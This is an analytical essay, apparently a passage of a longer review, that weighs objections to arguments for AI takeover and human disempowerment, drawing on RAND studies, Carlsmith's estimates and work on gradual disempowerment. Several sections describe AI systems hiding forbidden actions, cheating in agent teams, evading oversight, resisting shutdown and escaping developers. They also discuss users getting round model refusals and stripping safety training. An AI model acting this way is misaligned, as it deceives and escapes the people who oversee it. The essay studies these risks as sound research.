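*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google DeepMind's safety report for a new model, reported no significant speed-up. Decrypt summarized the report in October in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a human had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. The new model scored above that trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

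A month later, The News International reported an interview in which the DeepMind executive Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains. He may have been describing newer work, or may have meant that AI was helping without changing the overall rate of progress. Naam's argument allows for the second possibility, because if ideas are getting harder to find, AI might have to contribute more each year just to keep progress steady. Either way, an executive's remark is weaker evidence than a measured trend.

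The results may differ because Anthropic and Google use different models, measure progress with different indexes and may organize research differently. Google's result limits how far METR's finding generalizes but doesn't refute it, and a speed-up at a single company would be enough for the sudden takeover scenario. Still, Google's result weakens the argument that powerful coding agents automatically lead to an intelligence explosion.

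METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models in mid-July were low. But METR finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

On this evidence, the capability premise is well supported, and most of the objections to it are to particular ideas of superintelligence. The speed claim is still unproven, but it has more support than it did a year earlier, when critics could say that nobody had measured any acceleration.

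### If gains are slow

If the critics are right that progress will be slow, and AI takes several decades to reach superintelligence, the scenario of a sudden takeover by one system no longer applies. Rivals, governments and safety researchers would have time to respond before any system was far ahead. Tarsney's result about absolute power would also matter less, since no system would have a realistic chance of such power early on.

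A takeover by many AI systems would not require a leap in capability. Slow progress would help by giving developers many generations of AI to learn from and letting companies test each one before depending on it. But it would help less with faults that appear only when an AI is able to seize power. Competition could also lead firms to deploy systems with known faults.

Slow progress might even make it easier to lose control of AI gradually. If AI takes over one task at a time, each step can look reasonable, and people may never feel they have to decide whether to stop. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect adoption to be slow even if capabilities rise quickly. Slow adoption would delay the loss of control but not necessarily prevent it.

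Among the risks from AI, misuse depends least on how fast capabilities improve. An AI could help a group build a biological weapon while still being worse than people at most other work. Slower progress would, however, leave more time to prepare vaccines, screen DNA orders for dangerous sequences and restrict access to the most capable models.

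## Objections to the claim that AI could defeat humanity

Slow progress would give people more time to prepare a defense against AI, but the defense would still have to work. The defeat premise is that no defense would stop misaligned AI from taking power, and the loss premise is that the result would be a permanent catastrophe. AI could take permanent control of humanity and leave billions of people alive, so the common objection that AI couldn't kill everyone refutes neither premise.

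### Damage, control and extinction

| Outcome | What happens | Is it AI doom? |
|---|---|---|
| Great damage | AI causes death or destruction on a large scale, but people recover and stay in charge | No |
| Permanent control | AI decides humanity's future, and people can never take that power back | Yes |
| Extinction | Every human dies | Yes |

Evidence that AI could cause one kind of catastrophe may be weak evidence that it could cause another. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that an argument for extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail, even though people live in many places and very different conditions. An argument for permanent control has to explain why people could never regain their influence. The paper also considers a collapse so severe that the survivors can never rebuild.

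Some writers treat extinction and disempowerment together. Dung (2024), in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, argues that AI will have permanently disempowered humanity by 2100, and gives extinction as his example. Extinction is one way to lose all power, but a reader who finds it implausible may wrongly reject the broader claim too. By contrast, the researcher David Dalrymple, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), puts extinction 10 to 20 years away and an irrecoverable loss of control only one to five years away.

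Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* predicts that a takeover by misaligned AI would kill a large fraction of people but probably not everyone. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* puts the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths closer to 50% than to 99%. These are rough guesses, but they show that people can take seriously the premise that AI could defeat humanity and still doubt that extinction would follow. Strong evidence against extinction would undermine MIRI's version of the doom argument, which predicts extinction, but not Carlsmith's, which requires only that humanity be disempowered.

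### RAND's study of extinction

In 2025 RAND, an American research institute, published a study of whether AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They then tried to disprove this by examining how AI might exploit nuclear war, disease and climate change.

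They concluded that extinction would be very hard to cause but not impossible. Even if an AI launched every nuclear warhead in the world, more than 12,000 in all, some people would probably survive. They considered engineered diseases a plausible extinction threat, but communities that isolated themselves would be a major obstacle. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, though a deliberate, much more extreme change to the atmosphere could.

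The team found that an AI would need to meet four conditions:

1. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective.
2. It would have to control the physical systems that create the threat.
3. It would have to persuade people to help and hide its actions for long enough to succeed.
4. It would have to keep operating after the people who support it were gone.

Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI that meets all four conditions, perhaps by accident. The team also couldn't rule out extinction by disease or by deliberate climate change, so the study is less reassuring than its main finding suggests. But it is good evidence that causing extinction is much harder than causing an enormous disaster.

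The team asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of civilization as extinction. They also left out the route that MIRI emphasizes, in which an AI with no interest in killing anyone gradually uses up the land, energy and materials that people need to survive. The first condition would not apply to that route.

In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory replied that a future AI would have no reason to limit itself to those three threats, and that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the country's population. An AI that had taken control could then cause extinction by any means and at its own pace.

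The comparison shows that controlling people can take far less killing than exterminating them, but not that the control would last. The German occupation ended after five years, when other countries defeated Germany. An AI that ruled the world would have no outside enemy, but it would first have to subdue many countries, several with nuclear weapons. RAND's study provides little evidence about whether an AI could do this.

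### Experiments, materials and time

Pinker's point that knowledge depends on observation and experiment is also an objection to the claim that AI could defeat humanity. Even a brilliant AI might need years of laboratory work and construction before it had a decisive new technology.

Suppose a project would take human researchers ten years, eight for thinking and two for experiments and building. An AI that thought 10,000 times as fast, like the one MIRI imagines, would finish the thinking in about seven hours, but the experiments and building would still take two years. If they took eight of the ten years, faster thinking would save only two. A clever AI could shorten the wait by choosing better experiments or running many at once, but it would need more equipment and probably more people, making the project harder to hide.

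Grace adds that some tasks leave little room to improve on human performance. An AI can't beat a competent player at tic-tac-toe, and it probably can't forecast the weather much further ahead than people can, because weather is chaotic. She guesses that many important tasks leave plenty of room. An AI may also need only a small advantage to win a contest with people, unless they adapt. In one future she describes, advertising becomes much more effective, but people soon become much better at resisting it.

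In 2026 AI became much better at the thinking part of research. Alexander cites the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem as a sign of how far models have come. It took about 10,000 AI agents 88 hours, Live Science reported in September, but mathematics doesn't require a laboratory. The OpenAI records discussed earlier show agents completing more research tasks without help, but those tasks are also done on computers.

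Physical delays would slow an AI at any level of intelligence, so this objection applies even to very capable systems. It is a good reason to doubt that an AI could invent a decisive weapon in a few days. It is much weaker against the methods Carlsmith lists, such as theft, hacking and paying human helpers, because they need no new science.

### Organized humanity as the rival

People often argue that humans dominate other species because they are more intelligent, so a more intelligent AI would dominate humans. Grace thinks this confuses individuals with societies. She imagines Alice, a Stone Age genius who might spend all day getting a pot of water, and Bob, an average man today who can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob is more powerful because he belongs to a society that has accumulated knowledge and learned to coordinate. On this view, an AI somewhat smarter than any person would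 still be far weaker than humanity. Building the first atomic bombs took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the mathematician John von Neumann.

Grace also points out that greater intelligence often brings little power. Elephants are smarter than gnats but do not rule them, and by one rough estimate people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. An AI might have no property, vote or wages, and its owners would keep what it earned. The blogger titotal likewise expects early hostile AIs to be fallible and beatable. But Grace concedes that AI would probably be better than people at absorbing shared knowledge and at coordinating, and a misaligned AI might steal the resources that society refused to give it.

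In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky replies that AIs could have a society too. He argues that if AIs with human-like skills were about as numerous as people and wanted to disempower humanity, humanity would have "a civilization-level problem" even without superintelligence.

The figures in *AI 2027* show how much depends on the number of copies. At its height, Agent-4 has 300,000 copies that each think about fifty times as fast as a person:

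300,000 × 50 = 15 million human-equivalent thinkers

That is 150 times the workforce that built the atomic bomb but less than 0.2% of the world's population. Such a group would not outthink humanity as a whole, but it might defeat a particular company or government if people failed to coordinate.

Grace's objection holds as long as there is little AI labor in total, or most of it goes to the tasks people intended. The first condition is becoming less likely to hold, since a company can now put thousands of agents on a single problem. The evidence on the second is mixed. Cheating spread through Vaid's teams of agents, but nothing suggests that the agents had a common plan against their operators. The fact that a company can direct 10,000 agents toward one goal is also not evidence that the agents could secretly organize around a goal of their own.

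### Defense by other AI

People could use AI tools of their own against a hostile AI. Grace argues that we should therefore compare advanced AI with people who have the best available tools. An AI art system would have been far faster than an artist in 2015, but hardly faster than an artist using the AI art tools of late 2022. If people can use AI without goals of its own for most important work, a rogue system's advantage may stay small.

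A commenter on her essay objects that two AIs working together will outperform an AI working with a slower human. This matters most in fast conflicts such as cyberattacks, where waiting a minute for approval could be damaging, but consulting a person adds little delay to decisions that take weeks. Defense by other AI therefore depends less on how capable AI is overall than on the gap between attackers and defenders, and it would weaken if one system improved so quickly that defenders fell far behind.

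Bales (2024) suggests in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that people could ally with some AI systems against others. The risk of retaliation might then lead an AI to trade with people instead of using force. But people would need something to offer their allies, and AI systems might find it easier to cooperate with each other than with people. Defenders built on the same model as the attacker could also share its faults. In Vaid's experiments, warnings from honest agents reduced cheating but didn't stop it, so some AI systems can help correct others but aren't a reliable defense.

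Emergency measures look less promising. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, a worldwide internet shutdown, and specialized AI built to fight the rogue system. Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025) reports that Vermeer found none of them reliable and that each risked catastrophic side effects. This weakens the claim that people could always shut down an AI that had spread around the world.

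Hardening infrastructure in advance may be a better approach. According to *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try*, another RAND paper expresses optimism that people can design practical safeguards for critical systems in the United States, even against superintelligence. If these safeguards worked, they would also protect against a criminal, a government or a company that used AI to seize power, so they would cover more of the four scenarios than better alignment alone. But this optimism is weak evidence that the safeguards would hold against a superintelligent attacker.

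### Warning from early failures

Many critics expect the first AI systems that seek power to be clumsy and to fail in ways people notice. The usual reply is that a patient AI would behave well until it could win, but it might not have time to wait. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* points out that an early misaligned AI has an alignment problem of its own, because its developers will soon build a stronger successor that may not share its goals. Unless it can solve that problem secretly, it may decide to escape while it is still weak. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 solves the problem and builds a loyal successor.

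If alignment is as hard as MIRI thinks, early and visible takeover attempts become more likely. To see how much such warnings could help, suppose hostile AIs make 100 attempts to take over, and the first has a 1% chance of success.

| What people do after each failure | Chance that at least one attempt succeeds |
|---|---|
| Nothing, so the chance stays at 1% | 63% |
| Improve their defenses, so the chance halves each time | About 2% |

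The lower figure assumes that people respond to every failure and that each failure helps them prevent the next. But AI will also improve between attempts, which could cancel those gains. Developers who try to correct a system may also teach it to hide its behavior, as Carlsmith warned.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that existing AI systems could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). To do so, they would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Axios also points to recent cases of AI agents acting maliciously without human direction.

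Such incidents support the prediction that warnings will come. People have acted on some warnings, as OpenAI did when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. But AI can now complete longer tasks than it could a year ago, and Lindsey's team has investigated systems that tried to cover up forbidden actions. We know only about the cover-ups that people caught, so we can't tell how many others succeeded. This objection assumes that AI will remain worse at hiding its actions than people are at detecting them, and the 2026 evidence makes that assumption less safe.

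Governments would also have to agree on what a warning means. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran four sessions of an exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants had to work out what the attack meant for national security and recommend a response to the president. In a real crisis, officials might have to do this while the agents were still spreading.

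### Dependence on people

AI runs on electricity and chips, and people operate the mines, factories and power stations that supply them. An AI that killed those people too early would soon stop working. This is a strong argument against extinction in the near future, and it matches the last of the RAND team's four conditions. It is much weaker against permanent control, because rulers have always depended on the work of people they controlled. An AI could pay, deceive or threaten workers to keep its machines running.

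Bales describes a "Goldilocks zone" in which AI is strong enough to overpower people but still benefits from their labor or has reason to fear them. A much weaker AI couldn't control people, and a much stronger one might have no reason to. Bales is unsure whether any system would fall within this zone. Even if none did, a very powerful AI could still harm people without controlling them, by taking the resources they need.

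AI's dependence on human workers will protect against extinction only until machines can do the necessary physical work. RAND warns that combining human-level AI with mobile, dexterous robots could create a vulnerability throughout society, and recommends specialized robots with strong security. Companies have tested humanoid robots in car factories, but handling parts on a production line is far easier than keeping a power grid, a mine and a chip plant running without people. AI still seems far from being able to survive without human workers, though it is closer than it was a few years ago.

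### Would losing control be a catastrophe?

Few people would deny that extinction is a catastrophe, but permanent control by AI is harder to judge because people could lose power in different ways. Bales distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment.

| Kind | What it means |
|---|---|
| Domination | AI has illegitimate power over people and can make them do things they otherwise wouldn't |
| Incapacitation | People can no longer build good lives, with food, shelter, friendships and meaning |
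| Disenfranchisement | People have little or no say in the direction of civilization |

Humanity could lose its influence over most of the future while individual lives go very well. In one of Bales's examples, people run a flourishing society on Earth while AI controls the rest of the galaxy. Power over people also isn't always domination. A basketball coach who decides how the players train, with their consent and for their benefit, doesn't dominate them.

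Bales also argues that AI gaining power does not necessarily mean humans losing it. Instrumental convergence is mainly about power *to* do things, rather than power *over* others, which one side can gain only if the other loses it. An agent can become able to do more without taking power from anyone else. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may become rich and also give other people more years to pursue their own plans.

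AI could still disempower people by competing with them for resources or by using its abilities to control them. Bales thinks the severe cases are most likely if AI has goals spanning long periods and huge areas. A system asked only for advice on a stock trade in the next minute has little use for the whole economy, while one whose goal is to make as much money as possible, forever, might never stop acquiring resources. Many systems with modest goals could also together leave people with too little, though Bales doesn't examine that case in detail.

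Some critics think that giving up control could be good for humanity. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) warn in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose influence without any takeover. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* responds that well-aligned AI could govern better than selfish, closed-minded and incompetent humans, so refusing to hand over decisions might be a grave mistake.

This is a serious objection to treating every loss of control as a catastrophe, but it is less relevant to the takeover scenarios. In those scenarios, the AI's goals are badly wrong, so a critic who expects it to rule well is disputing the misalignment premise. A takeover could still leave people with comfortable lives if the AI cared about them a little or found it easier to leave them alone. Whether that would be an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense depends on how much better the future could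 have been under human control, which is partly a question of values.

Bales adds that the answer may depend on when we ask. If AI systems with moral status already existed in large numbers, it might be just for them to have more influence than humans, but that isn't a reason to create them. People under permanent AI rule would also have no way to correct their rulers if they were treated worse over time. So anyone who accepts such a future because life in it would be good has to explain why it would stay good.

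## Scenarios without a power-seeking takeover

Most of the objections so far are about what goals a misaligned AI would have and whether it could achieve them. But two of the four scenarios, gradual loss of control and catastrophe caused by people using AI, don't require an AI that seeks power. A critic who has answered the takeover scenarios still has to answer these two.

### How institutions could stop serving people

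Governments, markets and culture serve people partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think a less visible reason matters more: none of these systems can run without people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. An ideology that ruins its believers tends to disappear with them. In the United States, payments for labor have made up about 60% of the economy for over a century. If AI replaces human labor and judgment, institutions will have less reason to keep people healthy, educated and content.

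For example, a government might raise $100 billion a year in taxes, $70 billion from wages and $30 billion from profits.

1. Companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper and faster. Companies that refuse lose business.
2. The economy grows. Twenty years later the government raises $300 billion, but only $15 billion of it comes from wages.
3. The government now needs its workers much less. A strike that halved the tax on wages would once have cost it 35% of its revenue, and would now cost it 2.5%. Good schools no longer pay for themselves through higher wages.
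4. To keep up with rival countries, the government automates its army, police and civil service. Fewer people are in a position to refuse an order, and AI surveillance helps the police stop protests before they grow.
5. Most citizens live on government payments, while the AI companies that pay most of the taxes gain influence over the law. Elections continue, but politicians rely on AI to recommend laws, draft them and explain them.

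No AI in this example seeks power, and each may do exactly what its owner wants. Kulveit and colleagues therefore conclude that aligning individual systems with their developers' intentions isn't enough. They also doubt that healthy institutions would correct failing ones. The payments in step 5, for instance, prevent poverty but make people dependent on the state just as it stops needing them.

The closest real examples are rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, warns that governments living on AI revenue would likewise lose their incentive to look after people. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is false for Saudi Arabia and Oman, where most citizens live fairly well but have little say in government. Norway was a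 democracy before it found oil and still is. Oil states suggest that a government can ignore people whose taxes it doesn't need, but that strong institutions can prevent this. They can't show what would happen if a government needed no human soldiers or officials either, because every oil state still needs both.

The loss of influence could be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable and may even get richer, but they have less and less say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they can't meet their basic needs, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in extinction.

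### A collapse with many small causes

Institutions could also break down altogether. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is a single abrupt event, usually caused by one superintelligence. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

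Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, AI-made fakes have destroyed trust in public information, and criminals can attack critical networks through insecure household devices. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, governments fail to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

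Civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that damage can spread worldwide, but the world recovered, partly because the same connections carried vaccines and aid. The collapse would have to be permanent to count as AI doom, and its permanence is the least well-supported step in her scenario.

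### Resistance and adaptation

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe only feedback that makes matters worse. People who lose jobs, rights or status often organize, and their opposition can slow a technology down or change how others use it. Jedlička borrows an image from *War and Technology*, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

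This is a good reason not to treat the loss of control as inevitable. But Jedlička expects serious social conflict rather than a smooth correction, so the objection makes the future less predictable but not necessarily safer. Protest is also most effective while a government still depends on the protesters, and in the tax example that dependence is mostly gone by step 4.

Handing work to AI doesn't by itself disempower people. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, people still have meaningful influence if they can shape important goals, challenge decisions and revise the rules that govern AI. Since AI doom requires a permanent loss, a critic only has to show that some way of reversing course will survive, even if people don't resist every step.

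Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that slow change would give people time to understand the problem, and that powerful AI could help them solve it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that limits on AI cost money, which gives companies a reason to get around them. If only some countries adopt such limits, the most powerful economies may be the ones where people have the least influence. Davidson's argument is therefore stronger if the leading countries can coordinate.

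### Ownership, votes and loyal advisers

People might lose their wages but keep their property. Davidson points out that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn money, governments could tax more than half of it and give the revenue to people. Human customers would also still decide which films, news and ideas succeed. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which discusses how the law should treat AI agents, adds that people will still be able to vote for representatives and regulate AI.

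But legal rights don't always bring real power. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the work on gradual disempowerment, compares future owners to kings who formally held absolute power but became figureheads. He doubts that a small group of people who produce nothing and decide nothing could count on keeping a vast machine economy, though he says the outcome isn't certain. The comparison shows that people can keep formal control after losing actual control, but it is weaker as a picture of peaceful decline, since English and French kings lost much of their power through war and revolution.

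*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) gives a condition for when the law would protect people from AI that doesn't care about them:

AI's dependence on people + cost of conflict to the AI > share of resources people need

Suppose people need 2% of the available resources, while the AI would lose 1% of them without people's help and 0.5% in a conflict. Legal rights then won't be enough to protect people. Needing so little wouldn't guarantee their safety either, since even a small share can be worth taking. This argument is much weaker if AI systems faithfully serve human owners. The danger then is that those owners, or the officials who enforce the law, stop respecting other people's rights.

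Davidson's other main objection is that aligned AI could warn people about what they were about to lose and help them prevent it. Kulveit replies in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* that companies and governments would have AI representatives too, and better ones. Today a person suing a large company can sometimes outsmart it, because the company also relies on human brains. A cheap personal AI would probably lose to the company's much more powerful one. A company's AI systems could also share information and work toward one aim, whereas millions of personal AIs would serve people who disagree. Kulveit still thinks personal AIs would help somewhat, but he expects people to need a state committed to protecting their influence.

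This reply explains how ordinary citizens could lose power better than it explains how everyone could. Davidson finds it hard to see why the heads of the leading governments and AI companies would let themselves be disempowered if they had truthful, superintelligent advisers. They would be few enough to coordinate fairly easily. He can imagine everyone losing power if AI is mildly misaligned, many companies compete, and customers prefer systems that flatter them and play down the danger. But he guesses that if developers solve alignment, this outcome is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

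So the objections make it less likely that *all* humans gradually lose control, but a few people could still end up with nearly all the power. Relative disempowerment might also fall short of an existential catastrophe, depending partly on one's values.

### People using AI against other people

A small group could use AI to attack or rule everyone else. RAND's finding that extinction is very hard to cause applies whether an AI or a person plans the attack. A group that seizes power doesn't have to kill many people, but it has to keep that power permanently.

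Even dictators currently depend on soldiers to fight and officials to carry out their orders. *AI-enabled coups* warns that advanced AI could remove this check. It says that leaders of major AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to attempt a coup, and that one is possible even in an established democracy.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes several ways this could happen. A ruler could replace human supporters with AI that obeys commands. A group outside government could build an automated army, or use a cyberattack to take over an existing one, which would also disarm the group's opponents. A company or country could turn a temporary technological lead into permanent dominance.

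Permanence is again the hardest part to establish. Dictatorships have ended because supporters deserted, citizens revolted, foreign armies invaded or rulers died without a secure successor. Obedient AI would reduce the threat of desertion and revolt, but it would offer less protection against rival countries with similar AI, unless one group had already gained a large lead. Robin Hanson's argument that innovations spread between competitors also applies here, and a fast intelligence explosion would weaken it in the same way.

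### Why alignment can make misuse easier

An AI with badly wrong goals is a poor tool for a would-be dictator, who can't rely on it to follow a long plan. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that successful alignment removes this obstacle. It defines alignment as a match between an AI's goals and those of some group of people, the alignment target. If the target is a handful of company executives, an AI can be perfectly aligned and still give no weight to anyone else's interests.

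Some current alignment methods also make AI more useful to criminals. Training a model to be helpful and honest makes it more likely to give accurate answers to dangerous questions. Developers train models to refuse such requests, but users keep finding ways around the refusals. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, can remove much of its safety training with a little further training. They can then use the same alignment methods to make it serve their own goals. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", which introduced a method for training a model on feedback from another AI, acknowledges that the method could make harmful systems easier to build.

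Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think this tradeoff is inevitable. Developers could align AI with the interests of everyone it might affect, or align it well enough to prevent a takeover without making it obey every order. An AI trained this way might refuse to help with a coup. But its refusal protects people only if the plotters can't retrain it, and the leaders of an AI company may be able to. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore also recommend making models harder to manipulate, controlling what they can do and, above all, governing them well.

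### Which objections carry over

Objections about an AI's own motives mostly don't apply to these scenarios, because people supply the motives. Objections about physical limits and human defenses are more useful, especially against misuse scenarios. The collapse Kasirzadeh describes combines gradual damage with deliberate attacks, so an objection to either would make it seem somewhat less likely.

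| Objection from the preceding sections | Gradual loss of control | Attack by people using AI | Seizure of power by a small group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI may lack stable goals of its own | No | No | No |
| Training can give AI good goals | Partly: honest advisers help, but competition remains | Partly: AI may refuse, but obedient AI makes attacks easier | Partly: AI may refuse, unless the group can retrain it |
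| AI has no drive to dominate, or little reason to seek power | No | No | No |
| AI may not reach the required capability | Yes, but no one has identified a limit that would stop it | Partly: a narrow skill may be enough | Yes, with the same weakness |
| Progress will be slow | Partly: more time to respond, but each step may look harmless | Partly: more time to build defenses | Partly: rivals have time to catch up |
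| Experiments and construction take time | Only as a delay | Yes, if the attack needs new physical technology | Partly: persuasion and hacking need little construction |
| Organized people with their own AI can defend themselves | Partly: there may be no attacker to resist | Yes | Yes, unless the group controls the best AI |
| Early failures will give warning | Partly: the warnings may be hard to recognize | Partly: a first attack could be severe | Partly: a first coup could succeed |
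| AI depends on human workers | Yes, until AI and robots replace them | No | Yes, until AI replaces soldiers and officials |
| Human extinction is very hard to cause | No, because people can lose control and survive | Yes | No, because the group needs only control |
| Losing control could be good for people | Partly, if AI governs well and people can accept the loss of influence | No | Only if the rulers are benevolent and stay so |

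## Combining the objections into one estimate

The objections so far weaken several premises without clearly refuting any of them. To estimate their combined effect, a critic has to express each one as a change in probability and then combine the results. The arithmetic is easy, but the resulting estimate can be misleadingly high or low.

### Carlsmith's six numbers

The usual starting point is Carlsmith's report, which gives a number for every step, assuming the earlier ones are true:

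0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

The combined estimate is a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. Two claims, each given a probability of 0.40, lower it most. The first is that it is much harder to build AI that won't seek power than AI that will but still looks attractive to use. Carlsmith doubted this because training against visible power-seeking might be quite effective, and tests should reveal many failures before release. The second is that power-seeking AI that had already done over a trillion dollars of damage would go on to disempower nearly everyone. Damage of a trillion dollars, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still far short of humanity losing control of the world.

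An objection lowers the probability assigned to one of the steps. A critic who halves both figures of 0.40 gets an overall estimate of 1.3%. Someone who gives every step a probability of 0.9 gets 53%, so a person can have some doubt about every step and still think doom more likely than not. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the steps, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

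By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to over 10%. Greater confidence in the first step, that such AI will be possible and affordable by 2070, could explain only part of that increase. Even if he were certain of that step, the original 5% would rise to just 8% if the other numbers stayed the same. The rapid progress of 2026 therefore has a limited effect on this calculation unless it also changes the estimates for alignment or defeat.

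### The reviewers' answers

Open Philanthropy asked a dozen or so people to review the report, and *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) collects their probabilities. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same questions to 21 superforecasters. The table compares Carlsmith's probabilities with those of two of the philosophers who reviewed the report and with the superforecasters' medians from May 2023.

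| Step | Carlsmith | Tarsney | Thorstad | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Such AI is possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 55% | 75% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 80% | 20% | 90% |
| Alignment is much harder than attractive misalignment | 40% | 50% | 0.1% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do great damage | 65% | 40% | 30% | 25% |
| They disempower nearly everyone | 40% | 50% | 0.5% | 5% |
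| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 80% | 98% | 40% |
| Product | 5% | 3.5% | 0.00002% | 0.2% |

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, put the total above 77%.

Thorstad's total is over 200,000 times smaller than Carlsmith's, and his answers on alignment and disempowerment alone account for a factor of 32,000. In the LessWrong discussion of *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, one reader laughed at his total, and another correctly replied that extreme probabilities are not wrong in principle. But they need the right kind of support. In his review, Thorstad asked for a more positive argument for instrumental convergence. This is an undercutting objection, and it justifies a figure as low as 0.1% only for someone whose estimate was already near that.

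The superforecasters thought alignment would be harder than Carlsmith did, but they were far more confident that people would contain the damage. Their low figure for the last step is partly a judgment about values. Their direct estimate for the whole catastrophe was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the steps. The gap may exist because a group's median for the total need not equal the product of its medians for the steps, or because multiplying many steps tends to produce numbers that are too low.

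### Splitting a claim into too many steps

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He listed six stages Trump had to get through and gave each a 50% probability. Some months later Trump had passed four of them, so Silver's method implied a 25% chance of the nomination, but traders on prediction markets put it at 74%.

Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy and attributes it to three habits. People don't revise their view enough when they imagine the earlier stages succeeding. For example, a candidate who has survived four stages is clearly stronger than they thought. They also overlook other possible routes to the same outcome. And they avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%, so every added stage lowers the combined probability. Someone who gives each stage 70% will get 34% for a claim with three stages, 12%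 with six and 3% with ten.

This may have happened with Carlsmith's report. One reviewer, Ben Garfinkel, was surprised that his own answers implied only 0.4%, because he would have guessed a couple of percent. He and Carlsmith agreed that the number of steps might have lowered the result. Carlsmith also tried a version with three steps, which gave

0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20 ≈ 0.046

or nearly the same total. But he admitted that he was already used to thinking in six steps, so this is a weak check.

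Yudkowsky's worst example of the fallacy was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) will work. Kaufman objected to the label. He had already made each probability conditional on the earlier steps, and he wanted to see how well the method performs before anyone called it a trap. A commenter recalled that top forecasters used it all the time in a large forecasting project. Kaufman is right that the multiplication is valid, because the product of properly conditional probabilities is the probability that every step is true. Any error comes from the numbers people put in or the routes to the outcome that they leave out.

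Supporters of the doom argument can make the opposite mistake. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that someone who lists many separate routes to an outcome, and slightly overestimates each, can make almost anything look likely. Ten routes with a 5% chance each add up to 50%, even if 1% each is more realistic. Estimating the total directly as well, and explaining any large gap between the two estimates, helps guard against both mistakes.

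### Premises that depend on each other

Suppose three premises all depend on how difficult alignment is, and it is equally likely to be hard or easy.

| | Alignment is hard | Alignment is easy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of each premise | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Probability of all three | 72.9% | 0.1% | 36.5% |

Multiplying the three averages gives 12.5%, about a third of the correct figure, because it treats the premises as independent. If the first premise is true, alignment is probably hard, so the probability of the second rises from 50% to 82%. If both are true, the third has a probability of 89%. Multiplying 0.50, 0.82 and 0.89 gives the correct figure. Multiplying probabilities for Thorstad's unconditional versions of the premises would therefore give the wrong result.

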